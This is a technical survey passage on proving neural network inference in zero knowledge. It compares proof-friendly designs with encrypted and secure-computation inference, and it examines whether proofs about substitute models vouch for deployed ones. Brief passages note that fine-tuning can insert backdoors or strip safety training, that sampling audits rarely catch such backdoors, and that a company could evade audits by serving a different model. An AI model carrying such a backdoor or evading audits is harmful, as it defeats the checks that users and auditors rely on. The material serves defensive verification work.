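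They then built four small networks with two convolutions each. One used polynomial activations and average pooling, and took 289 seconds to prove. Replacing one of its two polynomials with ReLU barely changed the time, which was 291 seconds. A network with ReLU and no pooling took 70 seconds, because its convolutions moved two positions at a time and so produced a quarter as many values. It also needed 11 gigabytes of memory instead of almost 60.

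The fourth network, with ReLU and max-pooling, ran out of memory at 125 gigabytes. Akor and colleagues conclude that ReLU is problematic in complete networks, but the fastest network also used ReLU, so max-pooling is a more likely cause. Their comparison covers proving time, proof size and memory, but not accuracy, which anyone searching for a network design would have to weigh against all three.

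In Akor and colleagues' experiments, proving time grew with roughly the 0.89th power of the number of constraints, so halving the constraints would save about 46% of the time. They suggest basing an automated search for network designs on their published measurements. The resulting design would suit ezkl, but another network could work better with a prover that handles linear layers differently, as the reversal between MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 shows.

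## What carries over from homomorphic encryption and secure computation?

Many of the polynomial activations and most of the ReLU-saving methods in earlier sections come from research on private inference, in which a company runs its network on data it must not see. Only some of these designs help in a proof, because a prover sees every value in the network. It can supply the result of a ReLU and then prove it correct, while a server that computes on encrypted data has to work out the ReLU without seeing its input.

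With homomorphic encryption, a hospital encrypts a scan and sends it to the company. The company adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, without decrypting them, and returns an encrypted answer that only the hospital can read. In secure multi-party computation, or secure computation for short, the hospital and the company exchange messages throughout the run, and the hospital learns the answer without either party learning the other's data.

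Neither technique alone guarantees that the company ran the right network. *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) makes the usual assumption that both parties follow the protocol but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. A company that broke the protocol could run a smaller model on the encrypted scan and still send the hospital a plausible answer.

### Levels, messages and checked values

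Most of the encrypted systems below use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. One ciphertext holds many values, and each operation applies to all of them at once. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, stores 32,768 values in one ciphertext. As in a finite field, multiplying two scaled numbers multiplies their scales. CKKS has a built-in operation that brings the scale back down, but each use consumes one of a limited number of levels. When none are left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext by "bootstrapping", which takes far longer than a multiplication. Designers therefore try to reduce the multiplicative depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent multiplications.

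Secure computation often works by secret sharing, in which the parties split a number *x* into two random-looking parts that add up to *x* and hold one part each. They can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages, because each party just adds its own parts. To multiply *x* and *y*, they use random numbers *a* and *b* and the product *c* = *ab*, which they share in advance. They reveal only *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, and then use

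*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

For *x* = 6, *y* = 7, *a* = 4 and *b* = 9, the differences are 2 and −2, and the formula gives 36 + 18 − 8 − 4 = 42. Each party can compute its part of this sum alone, so a multiplication takes one round of messages.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, ran BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model, on 512 tokens using secure computation. This took 59 seconds, compared with less than one second without it, and communication accounted for 46.4 of the 59 seconds. Each comparison takes seven rounds of communication in the system they used. Softmax took 34.1 seconds and the GeLU activations 9.6, while the matrix products took only 2.5.

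The work in a proof depends mainly on how many values the prover has to commit to and check. Comparisons need no extra messages between parties, and depth is not limited as long as the circuit rescales. But a proof needs a range check for every value it rescales, whereas CKKS rescales a whole ciphertext in one step. A network that suits CKKS can therefore be a poor match for a proof.

### One ReLU in three settings

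If the input to a ReLU is the 8-bit value −10, the correct output is 0. In an R1CS proof, the prover sees the −10 and proves the result with nine constraints, using binary digits that show the sign.

A server with a CKKS ciphertext of −10 can't tell that the value is negative. It can only add and multiply, so it needs a polynomial. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data*, start from the formula

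ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + *x* · sgn(*x*))/2,

where sgn(*x*) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. They approximate sgn by applying several polynomials in turn, so that the result ends up close to 1 or −1.

A simple polynomial, (3*x* − *x*³)/2, illustrates the idea. Dividing −10 by 128 gives −0.078, which lies between −1 and 1 as the method requires. Applying the polynomial once gives −0.117, twice gives −0.175, and nine times gives −0.9997. With this last value as the sign, the formula gives about −0.001 after multiplying by 128 again, close to the correct 0.

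Lee and colleagues use better polynomials to approximate the ReLU. Composing two of degree 15 keeps the error below 2⁻⁹ on the interval from −1 to 1. After scaling back up, the error is below 1/4, which is small enough to round to the right integer. This takes 15 multiplications and nine levels, while a single polynomial of similar accuracy would have degree 80 and take 18 multiplications. The difference is much larger for an error of 2⁻¹⁴, where three composed polynomials take 28 multiplications and a single one takes 98.

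In secret sharing, the parties might work modulo 256 and split −10, represented as 246, into the parts 100 and 146. Neither part alone reveals the sign. The top bits of the two parts together don't determine it, because adding the lower bits can produce a carry. Comparisons are slow because the parties must compute that carry in secret. Multiplying *x* by the sign bit then takes one more round of communication.

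| Setting | Square | ReLU of an 8-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| CKKS encryption | 1 level | 9 levels and a small error |
| Secret sharing | 1 round of messages | about 8 rounds |
| R1CS proof | 1 constraint | 9 constraints |

Levels are much scarcer than constraints, although the ratios look similar. Chielle and colleagues ran an entire encrypted ResNet-18 with 18 levels, so one ReLU of this kind would use half of them. A proof can contain millions of constraints, and a ReLU in a proof can include the rescaling that a square would need as a separate step.

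Some encryption schemes don't need polynomials. Lee and colleagues note that TFHE, which can encrypt individual bits, computes ReLU exactly, although it had been too slow for very deep networks. More recently, *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) presented high-precision versions of softmax, normalization and GELU for GPT-2 under TFHE.

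### Image classifiers on encrypted data

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach et al., 2016) classified encrypted handwritten digits with a small network that used *x*² as its activation. The network reached 99% accuracy and, by processing thousands of images together, made about 59,000 predictions per hour on one PC. A single prediction took 297.5 seconds, according to Riazi and colleagues. Square activations carry over well to proofs of shallow networks. *SafetyNets* used them a year later and needed no helper values.

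Lee and colleagues replaced ReLU and max-pooling in ResNet-152 with compositions of polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29, aiming to run existing networks without retraining them. The modified network reached 77.52% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.31% for the original. They ran this test on unencrypted images.

These polynomials are not useful in a proof. Their composition has degree 15 × 27 × 29 = 11,745, so the exact result would have thousands of times as many digits as the input, and the circuit would have to rescale several times within each activation. Each rescaling requires splitting a number into digits or doing a few lookups, but splitting the input into digits once would be enough to compute ReLU exactly.

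Chielle and colleagues went back to degree-2 activations and retrained the network. Their main achievement was using so few levels that the server never has to refresh a ciphertext. ResNet-18 needs 87 levels with the fourth-degree activation that Diaa and colleagues used, and a quadratic reduces this to 70. Merging batch normalization into neighboring operations lowers it to 53. Adjusting the weights so that each polynomial's leading coefficient is 1 lowers it to 35, because *x*² + *c*₁*x* + *c*₀ then takes one level instead of two. Letting each square share a level with the layer after it brings the total to 18.

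Across three ResNets and two datasets, the quadratic networks were on average 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the same networks with ReLU. Combining four quadratic ResNet-18s raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.96% to 77.43%, above the 76.22% of a single ReLU network. (Four ReLU networks would probably also do better than one.)

Classifying one encrypted CIFAR-10 image with a single ResNet-18 took 3,925 seconds on a machine with two 64-core processors. When Chielle and colleagues limited each group of weights to 64 different values, the time fell to 504 seconds and accuracy barely changed. For comparison, Bionetta proved a ResNet-18 with ordinary ReLUs in 14.1 seconds on a 16-thread processor, although the network's weights were public.

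Few of the techniques that save levels also save work in a proof:

- **Leading coefficients of 1** help a little. Multiplying by a constant is free in R1CS, but a fractional coefficient adds fractional bits, so removing it slows the growth of the numbers.
- **Merged skip connections** can make a proof larger. A ResNet adds a block's input *y* to its output *x* before the activation. Chielle and colleagues expand the square of this sum into terms with *x*², *y*² and *xy*, which lets them merge it with batch normalization. In R1CS, the sum is free and squaring it takes one constraint, while computing the three products separately takes three.
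- **Fewer distinct weights** save the server from encoding the same number repeatedly. A proof with public weights gains no constraints from this, and one with hidden weights still needs a constraint for every product.

The network also has 17 activations. A proof can't handle nearly that many squarings without rescaling, and rescaling cancels most of the benefit of using squares.

### Polynomials in transformers

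*MPCFormer* replaces GeLU with *x*²/8 + *x*/4 + 1/2, and softmax with

(*x* + *c*)² / Σ(*x* + *c*)²,

where the sum runs over all the scores and *c* is a constant. Ordinary softmax is slow in secure computation because the exponential takes repeated squarings and the usual method first finds the largest score, which requires comparisons. The new formula needs neither, but it still has a division.

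Both replacements are crude. For example, the quadratic gives 0.5 at *x* = 0, where GeLU gives 0. Li, Shao and colleagues therefore train the new model to match the original's attention weights, intermediate values and outputs. On a set of film reviews, the new model was about as accurate as BERT-Base and 5.3 times as fast. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, it kept 97% of the original's performance and was 2.2 times as fast.

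Later systems often use more accurate polynomials. According to *Comet* (2025), SecFormer keeps the quadratic softmax but approximates GELU more closely, and Puma comes close to the original accuracy without retraining. But a polynomial needs a higher degree to cover a wider interval. For example, *MOAI* (2026) uses degree 23 for the tanh function inside GELU on inputs from −20 to 10.

*SPA* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026) evaluates such polynomials with fewer multiplications. For GELU, SiLU and similar activations, the values at *x* and −*x* differ by exactly *x*. SiLU, for instance, is 1.762 at 2 and −0.238 at −2. Each of these activations is therefore *x*/2 plus a remainder that is the same for *x* and −*x*, and a polynomial in *x*² can approximate that remainder. Times in this table are for one ciphertext with 32,768 values.

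| GELU method | Inputs from −5 to 5 | Inputs from −20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *SPA*, middle setting | 7 multiplications, 6 levels, 1.59 s | 12 multiplications, 8 levels, 4.74 s |
| *MOAI* | 23 multiplications, 8 levels, 5.16 s | 29 multiplications, 14 levels, 8.55 s |

In unencrypted tests without retraining, these polynomials changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 55.48% to 55.44% for Gemma-4-E2B and from 63.31% to 63.41% for Llama-3.2-3B. Li, Wu and Miao left softmax and normalization unchanged, so the tests cover only the activations. These results are still much better evidence than earlier results on small models that a current language model can use polynomial activations with its existing weights.

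These polynomials offer little benefit in a proof if the prover can use lookups. The middle setting takes seven multiplications on the narrower interval, with rescaling in between, while a lookup table gives the activation directly. The quadratic GeLU from *MPCFormer* needs only one multiplication, but it also needs rescaling and requires retraining.

Some designs combine homomorphic encryption with secure computation. *EncFormer* (2026) computes *x*², *x*³ and *x*⁴ on encrypted values, then uses secure computation to select one of several polynomials for each input. A prover works on unencrypted values, so it can select the polynomial directly and prove the choice with range checks.

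Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) also ran fully encrypted inference on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, using their open-source system Themis. They processed a 128-token input through all 32 layers on one graphics processor. According to *Cachemir*, Llama-3-8B is more sensitive to approximation errors than GPT-2 or TinyLlama, so an approximation that preserves accuracy in a small model may not do so in a larger one.

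### Binary networks in garbled circuits

XONN uses garbled circuits, a form of secure computation in which one party turns the computation into logic gates. That party picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's possible output labels so that only the matching input labels can decrypt them. The other party receives one label per input wire and decrypts the circuit gate by gate, without learning which bits the labels represent.

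XOR gates need no encrypted table. The two labels of every wire differ by the same secret string, so XORing the two input labels gives the correct output label. XNOR gates need no table for the same reason. An AND gate needs two encrypted entries, which take 32 bytes of communication.

Under these rules, a square takes more ANDs than a ReLU. For an 8-bit value that is already in binary, a ReLU takes seven ANDs, which set the seven lower bits to zero if the sign bit is 1. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes dozens of ANDs, and the count grows with the square of their length. Riazi and colleagues therefore used binary networks, which replace the multiplications of weights and activations with XNOR gates. Only counting the matches and comparing the count with a threshold require ANDs.

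The following table includes Gazelle, which uses homomorphic encryption for linear layers and garbled circuits for activations.

| Task | System | Time | Communication | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CryptoNets | 297.5 s | 372 MB | 98.95% |
| MNIST | Gazelle | 0.29 s | 8 MB | 99.0% |
| MNIST | XONN | 0.16 s | 38 MB | 98.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gazelle | 15.48 s | 1,236 MB | 81.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | XONN | 5.79 s | 2,599 MB | 81.85% |

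Riazi and colleagues report that XONN is 1,859 times as fast as CryptoNets, which is true for a single image. At 59,000 predictions per hour, however, CryptoNets takes only about 0.06 seconds per image, less than XONN. The lead over Gazelle also depends on the network connection, because XONN sends more data, and Riazi and colleagues tested it on a fast local network. (They also raised Gazelle's time on CIFAR-10 from the published 12.9 seconds to allow for a privacy protection missing from its code.)

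*FOBNN* speeds up the counting. XONN adds the bits in pairs, then adds the resulting numbers in pairs, and so on, which takes 502 ANDs for 256 bits. *FOBNN* instead feeds three bits with the same place value into an adder that returns a sum bit and a carry bit. Each adder takes one AND and leaves one bit fewer, so it takes between 247 and 256 ANDs to reduce 256 bits to a 9-bit count.

On a task that classifies RNA sequences, this made private inference up to 3.6 times as fast as with XONN's counting method. The binary networks were more accurate than the original network in 10 of 12 tests, but they also had two extra convolutional layers and more filters, so the result doesn't show that binary weights improve accuracy.

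*FOBNN*'s counting method is useful in a proof only if the prover works in a binary field, as Binius does, because counting takes no extra work in a prime field.

Counting constraints per neuron also leaves out the extra neurons a binary network may need to recover accuracy. In XONN, Riazi and colleagues made the layers 1.75 to 4 times as wide before removing the least useful neurons. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of products. In R1CS with hidden weights, a binary neuron with 256 inputs takes only 6% fewer constraints than an 8-bit one, so widening the layers by 5% would cancel the saving. With public weights, a binary neuron takes nine constraints instead of 26, so the binary network could be almost three times as wide before it needed as many constraints as the 8-bit one.

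### Hiding the input and proving the answer

The hospital may want to hide the scan from the company and also have proof that the company used the audited model. With homomorphic encryption, the company would have to prove that it did the right arithmetic on the ciphertexts. It couldn't supply the digits of a ReLU's input as helper values, because it couldn't see the input. So the network would need polynomial activations again, unless the company used a scheme like TFHE.

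Such a proof would cover far more arithmetic than a proof about plain values. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits each, or about 29 megabytes. Spread over 32,768 values, that is still 28 times the size of a 254-bit field element per value. Each level a designer saves makes the ciphertexts smaller, which would reduce the work of both the encrypted run and the proof. The methods of Chielle and colleagues are therefore useful here, including those that do nothing for an ordinary proof.

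| Design | Proof about plain values | Proof about encrypted inference with CKKS |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, as in CryptoNets | useful in shallow networks | useful, one level each |
| Composed polynomials, Lee and colleagues | no use | allow an existing network to run without retraining, but take many levels |
| Quadratic ResNets, Chielle and colleagues | little saving, because of rescaling | useful, with few levels and no refreshing |
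| Polynomial GELU and SiLU, *SPA* | little use if the prover has lookups | useful for models that can't be retrained |
| Binary networks, XONN and *FOBNN* | useful with public weights or in a binary field | poor match, because the sign function needs a high-degree polynomial |

Binary networks are a better match for secure computation that also protects against cheating. Riazi and colleagues explain that a standard method called cut-and-choose can add this protection to XONN. The company prepares many garbled copies of the circuit, the hospital opens some to check that they are correct, and the parties use the rest. This takes considerably more work and doesn't stop the company from entering different weights, so the circuit would also have to check the weights against the commitment. Cut-and-choose also convinces only the hospital, while an auditor who wasn't involved could check a proof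 later.

If the weights are public, the hospital can avoid all of this by running the network and making the proof itself, as a phone does with Bionetta. The scan then never leaves the hospital, and the prover can see every value, so the network can keep its ReLUs.

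## What does a proof about a proof-friendly network say about the original model?

A proof about a proof-friendly network doesn't, by itself, guarantee anything about the original model. It shows only that the committed network, with its integers, activations, lookup tables and rounding rules, gives the stated output on the stated input. If a company made that network from another model, by replacing ReLU with squares or by rounding the weights, the committed network is a substitute model, one that stands in for another in a proof. An auditor's findings about the original apply to the substitute only if someone shows that the two behave alike.

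Yoon and colleagues formalize this distinction for rounded models. The original relation contains every pair of input *x* and output *y* with M(*x*) = *y*, and the quantized relation contains every pair with M_Q(*x*) = *y*, where M_Q is the rounded model. The prover proves only the quantized relation. The fidelity error is a separate quantity, the average difference between M(*x*) and M_Q(*x*) over some distribution of inputs. The proof does not limit this error. A company could commit to the version of Llama-3.1-8B that coarse lookup tables had ruined and still produce valid proofs.

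A low average disagreement can also hide rare failures. Suppose a substitute misreads every scan that shows a disease found in one patient in 1,000, but agrees with the original on all other scans. The two models then disagree on only 0.1% of scans.

### Why equal accuracy isn't enough

Developers usually defend a substitute model by its accuracy. In tests by Ali and colleagues, a ReLU network classified 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a similar network with x² + x classified 83.0% correctly. The two must disagree on at least 1.6% of the images, and would disagree on 32.4% (15.4% + 17.0%) if they never misclassified the same image. On the 10,000 test images, that is between 160 and 3,240 disagreements. The maximum is unlikely because networks trained on the same data tend to share many mistakes, but the actual number can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores.

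*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in compressed language models by counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six ways of rounding a model and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips. Removing weights or whole layers also steadily increased flips while barely changing accuracy.

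Gains and losses can nearly balance, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right, because wrong answers change more often. In their figures for Llama2-70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. If the model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, 30 right answers would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points, although 83 answers had changed.

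Wrong answers change more often because the model's top option has a smaller lead. Llama2-70B's top option led the next one by 0.76 in probability on average when it was right, and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding changes these probabilities slightly, which reorders close options more easily. These changes can cancel out in perplexity, because some words become more likely and others less. On school mathematics problems, which take several steps of reasoning, 12–30% of answers flipped.

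Even counting flipped answers can miss a change in the model. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) rounded image question-answering models to 4 bits, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But the underlying yes/no scores moved toward those the models gave when average image data replaced the actual picture, so the rounded models may have relied less on what the picture showed.

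Some flips have nothing to do with the redesign, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that accounts for them. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the batch or switching software.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out much of what an auditor may care about, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, treats different groups alike, or is right as often as its stated confidence implies. An auditor has to test the substitute itself for these. Changes in behavior can also be deliberate. As Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, anyone who controls a model's fine-tuning can insert backdoors or remove its safety training.

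### Deploying the proof-friendly network itself

The gap disappears if customers receive the proof-friendly network's answers and the auditor tests that same network. The auditor has to use the committed integers with the same tables and rounding rules, because a floating-point copy can give different answers. Customers have to accept any accuracy lost in the redesign.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) considers it acceptable for a proof of inference to check the finite-field version of a model instead of the floating-point one. That is reasonable if the company returns the finite-field version's answer. If it returns the floating-point answer, even an honest company can't produce a proof when the two answers differ. Customers would then have to tolerate some missing proofs, and a dishonest company could return answers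 from a cheaper model and blame the missing proofs on the same mismatch.

A company might also save money by proving only some of its answers. This can work if it delivers the answers before it learns which ones it must prove. Otherwise, it can use the committed network for those answers and another model for the rest. If customers demand proofs for a random 1% of answers, a company that uses another model for 300 answers has about a 5% chance that none of those 300 is checked.

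Some proofs that take less computation may offer less protection when a company answers with a model other than the one it committed to. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines "other-model soundness" for this case. The definition assumes that the other model comes from a particular distribution, so it may not cover a replacement chosen for its similarity to the committed network.

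### Proving a bound on the difference

If the company keeps the original in service, it could prove that the two networks' scores never differ by more than some ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the substitute's two highest scores are 4.0 and 3.7. In the worst case, the original's scores are 3.9 and 3.8, so it still picks the same class. The same holds whenever the substitute's lead is more than 2ε. With a smaller lead, the original might have chosen another class.

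*ReluDiff* (2020) is an early method for showing that a changed ReLU network stays within such a bound. For polynomials that replace ReLU without retraining, Lee and colleagues prove a bound that grows layer by layer. Each activation adds its own approximation error to the error from earlier layers, and each linear layer can multiply the total. If every polynomial is off by at most 0.001 and every linear layer can enlarge errors tenfold, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 0.111 after three and about 1.1 million after ten. Real errors partly cancel, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case. The bound holds only if every value stays within the interval where the polynomial fits ReLU, and it doesn't cover networks whose weights changed in retraining.

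A guarantee that two networks always choose the same class would make a numerical bound unnecessary. But Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that checking whether two ReLU networks always agree in this way is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They propose a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs on which the network is confident. This guarantee can cover much larger regions of inputs, but it depends on the network's confidence, which a company could inflate or deflate in training.

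*SimCert* relaxes the requirement in another way, by allowing a small share of exceptions. In one test, Li, Song and Li (2026) compared an image classifier with a copy that had 10% of its neurons or weights pruned. When 30 pixels of an image varied by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two networks' outputs differed by no more than 0.1, with a probability of at least 99.99%. This result covers small variations of one image, and the probability assumes that the variations are random, whereas an attacker can search for the exceptions.

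These methods also assume that whoever checks the bound can see both networks' weights. If the weights are hidden, the company has to prove the bound cryptographically. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible structure for this argument, in which one proof shows that a simplified network is correct and another shows that the simplification is sound for the original. Nobody seems to have built a zero-knowledge version of this for a proof-friendly network and its original. Even with a zero-knowledge version, a dishonest company could commit to a fake original that resembles the substitute, so the commitment would have to match the model that the auditor tested.

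Comparing weights takes less work than comparing behavior. Shang and colleagues prove in zero knowledge that a fine-tuned model differs from a committed base model only by a small change, a low-rank change or a change to a few weights. A company could adapt this to rounding by using range checks to prove that each integer is a committed weight correctly rounded. However, Shang and colleagues stress that a proof about weights doesn't guarantee good behavior.

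Their test for small changes also appears to have a flaw. The prover adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this several times, and passes if every total is below a threshold. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. For a size limit of 1 and an error probability of 1%, their formulas give 19 totals and a threshold of about 4.06. By their theorem, if a change passes, its size is almost certainly below 1.34. But if a company changes a single weight by 3, the change has size 3 and always passes, because every total is 3 or −3.

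### Comparing answers on samples

An auditor can avoid these difficulties by running both networks on the same inputs and counting disagreements. If 3,000 randomly chosen scans produce none, the auditor can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on less than 0.1% of such scans. The method works for any redesign, including one that involved retraining.

The scans have to resemble those the company will see later. The company also has to commit to both networks before the auditor chooses the scans, because otherwise it could train the substitute to agree with the original on exactly them. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) uses verifiable randomness, which lets others check that nobody picked the random numbers to suit themselves. An auditor could choose the scans in the same way.

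A company can also prove test results without an auditor. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), organizations that train a model together each commit to a rounded model and prove its accuracy on a public dataset. Because the dataset is public, a dishonest participant can train on it and prove an accuracy that the model won't reach on new data.

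Proving that the substitute agrees with the original is much harder than proving the substitute's accuracy, because the company also has to prove the original's answers, which the substitute was built to avoid. Proving one token from Qwen2.5-14B in floating point would take an estimated 67 days, so 3,000 one-token samples would take about 550 years. An auditor with access to both models can run the comparison quickly, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

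Random sampling is also a poor way to find backdoors. If the substitute behaves differently on one input in a million, 3,000 samples have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input.

### Proving only a property

Sometimes a customer needs one property more than full agreement between the two networks. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital whose model predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms. A typo or a synonym shouldn't change the prediction. The paper's system, PANDA, proves this kind of robustness without revealing the weights. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines, carries the resulting limits from layer to layer, and proves that no small change to a given input can alter the predicted class. For digit classifiers with 2.9 million parameters, the proofs took less than six minutes.

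A property proved for a rounded network may not hold for the original model. Zhong and colleagues state that PANDA's proof covers the rounded calculation, not the robustness of the floating-point model. Most of the bounds PANDA computed differed from the floating-point ones by less than 7%, though the difference was 12.6% for a tiny network with 8-bit numbers. PANDA confirmed every robustness claim that the floating-point method confirmed.

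However, they tested only claims of that kind, so the result doesn't show whether PANDA would accept a claim that the floating-point method rejects, which is the error a dishonest company would look for. Zhong and colleagues mention another system, Azkaban, that provably accounts for rounding errors. A customer using PANDA could require the property to hold by a wide margin. The customer should also choose the inputs, since a company could pick ones on which its network happens to be robust.

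Robustness is much less likely to carry over when the activation changes, because squaring can greatly enlarge a small change in its input and ReLU can't. A robustness proof for a network with squares therefore gives little information about a ReLU network, and vice versa.

### ProxyZKP: proving one network and using another

*A polynomial proxy model approach to verifiable decentralized federated learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents ProxyZKP, a system that deliberately keeps the two networks separate. It is for federated learning, where several organizations train together by exchanging gradients instead of data. Each organization has a private network with ordinary activations, which makes its predictions and never leaves its machines, and a polynomial proxy, whose gradients it shares. The two networks learn partly from the correct labels and partly from each other's outputs.

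The proxy for handwritten digits has ten hidden neurons with quadratic activations. It reached 73% accuracy on MNIST (only about 65% according to the paper's text), compared with 80% for the private network. On CIFAR images, the proxy reached 53% and the private network 63%, so the two must disagree on at least 10% of the images and could disagree on as many as 84%.

The proof is meant to show that an organization calculated its proxy's gradient correctly. For one output and one image, the gradient is the slope of the proxy's output multiplied by

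(1 − β)(*p* − *y*) + β(*p* − *q*),

where *p* is the proxy's output, *y* is the label and *q* is the private network's output. In the tests, β was 0.5. If *p* is 0.6, *y* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, the result is −0.35, and training raises the proxy's output toward the label. But no proof covers *q*. A dishonest organization could enter −3 instead, which gives 1.6 and pushes the output the wrong way. The arithmetic would still be correct, so the proof would be valid.

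Organizations also add random noise to their gradients to protect their training data. They add it after making the proof, so the proof doesn't cover the gradients that the other organizations receive, and a dishonest organization could pass off any change as noise.

Even the proof of the gradient looks insecure as published. The prover commits to its polynomials only after the verifier sends a test point, and the checks confirm that they all have the same value at that point. A dishonest prover could commit to the constant 5 every time and pass without calculating a gradient.

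This also undermines the speed comparison. Li, Cheng and colleagues report 0.6 seconds per proof, compared with 7 seconds for a general-purpose proof system. For that system, they expanded the network into a polynomial with 308,505 terms. Computing the output and gradient layer by layer takes only about 16,000 multiplications per image.

Li, Cheng and colleagues argue that better integrity and privacy justify the proxy's lower accuracy. This is a fair argument for their purpose, which is to protect organizations from each other's bad updates, because the proxy is the network that the organizations share. But the private network makes every prediction that a patient or customer receives, so even a secure proof about the proxy would give an auditor no guarantee about those predictions.

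### Is a weaker but provable model worth having?

A less accurate model with a proof can be the better choice when the company running it has a reason to cheat. Suppose the company offers an unprovable model with 84.6% accuracy but might secretly serve a cheaper one with 75%. A provable model with 83.0% accuracy is better on average if the chance of a swap is greater than one in six. A proof could also let someone who disputes a medical or credit decision check that the company used the same model for them as for everyone else.

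The argument is weaker if the redesign greatly reduces accuracy. If the provable model scored 53% and the unprovable one 63%, as in the CIFAR tests of ProxyZKP, a customer would gain from the proof only if, without it, the company was likely to serve a model that scored below 53%.

Critics of substitute models worry that people may assume a cryptographic proof covers the model they are using, when it covers a simplified version. The company also has an incentive to tune the substitute until it passes the audit, without changing the original. Yoon and colleagues accept a version of this concern, writing that a proof is "meaningless in practice" if quantization degrades the model too much.

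The case for a modest, provable model assumes that the company deploys it. False assurance is a concern mainly when the company deploys a different model. A company that keeps using the original needs separate evidence that the original and the substitute agree, and this evidence is usually far weaker than the proof. For example, SafetyNets keeps the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a billion, but after 3,000 matching samples, the original could still disagree with the substitute on almost one input in 1,000.

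## Are provable and deployed models growing closer?

Companies can now prove many ordinary models directly, so they don't need substitutes for them. By late 2026, provers could handle language models with tens of billions of parameters, including their usual softmax, normalization and activation functions. Developers have also started releasing models with 4-bit weights, which suit proofs better than floating-point weights. But most provers still convert the whole computation to integer arithmetic, while most released models run partly in floating point, so the proved and deployed models can still give different answers.

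### Which ordinary models can be proved?

The usual test model is GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) proved GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, up to 185 times faster than an earlier general-purpose framework. Solberg gives the exact time as 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor and notes that the zkGPT paper doesn't state the number of tokens. Sanjaya and colleagues measured 147.7 seconds for zkGPT with 64 tokens on a 192-core machine. The extra cores made little difference because zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 threads, when the threads mostly wait for data from memory.

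Sanjaya and colleagues' own system, zkComposer, makes better use of those cores by splitting the proof into parts, without changing the network. Each part covers a few consecutive layers, and neighboring parts share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a prover can't change those values. With 12 parts running at once, proofs of GPT-2 were up to 4.83 times faster than with zkGPT. Splitting the text as well as the layers raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. zkGPT needs 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens. On machines with limited memory, zkComposer can prove the parts one after another, which reduces peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

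*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes how DeepProve, the prover in the precision tests on GPT-2, uses sum-check for matrix products and lookups for nonlinear functions. Xia and colleagues cite its developers' reported speed of 64 tokens per minute on a 24-core server. In tests by Yoon and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, each additional token took just under two seconds, and most of the proving time was fixed overhead. The average time per token on a short text therefore makes a prover look much slower than it would be on a long one.

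Other projects are meant to cover many kinds of models. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) translates a network into small standard operations, each with its own proof method, and then merges the proofs into one. It supports 61 kinds of layers, enough for every model in the edge-computing part of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) similarly builds proofs for language models from reusable parts. *Jolt Atlas* is designed for ordinary devices and proved nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, in 14 seconds on a laptop. Polyhedra advertises that its *zkPyTorch* takes about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B and 2.2 seconds for the image classifier VGG-16, each on a single processor core.

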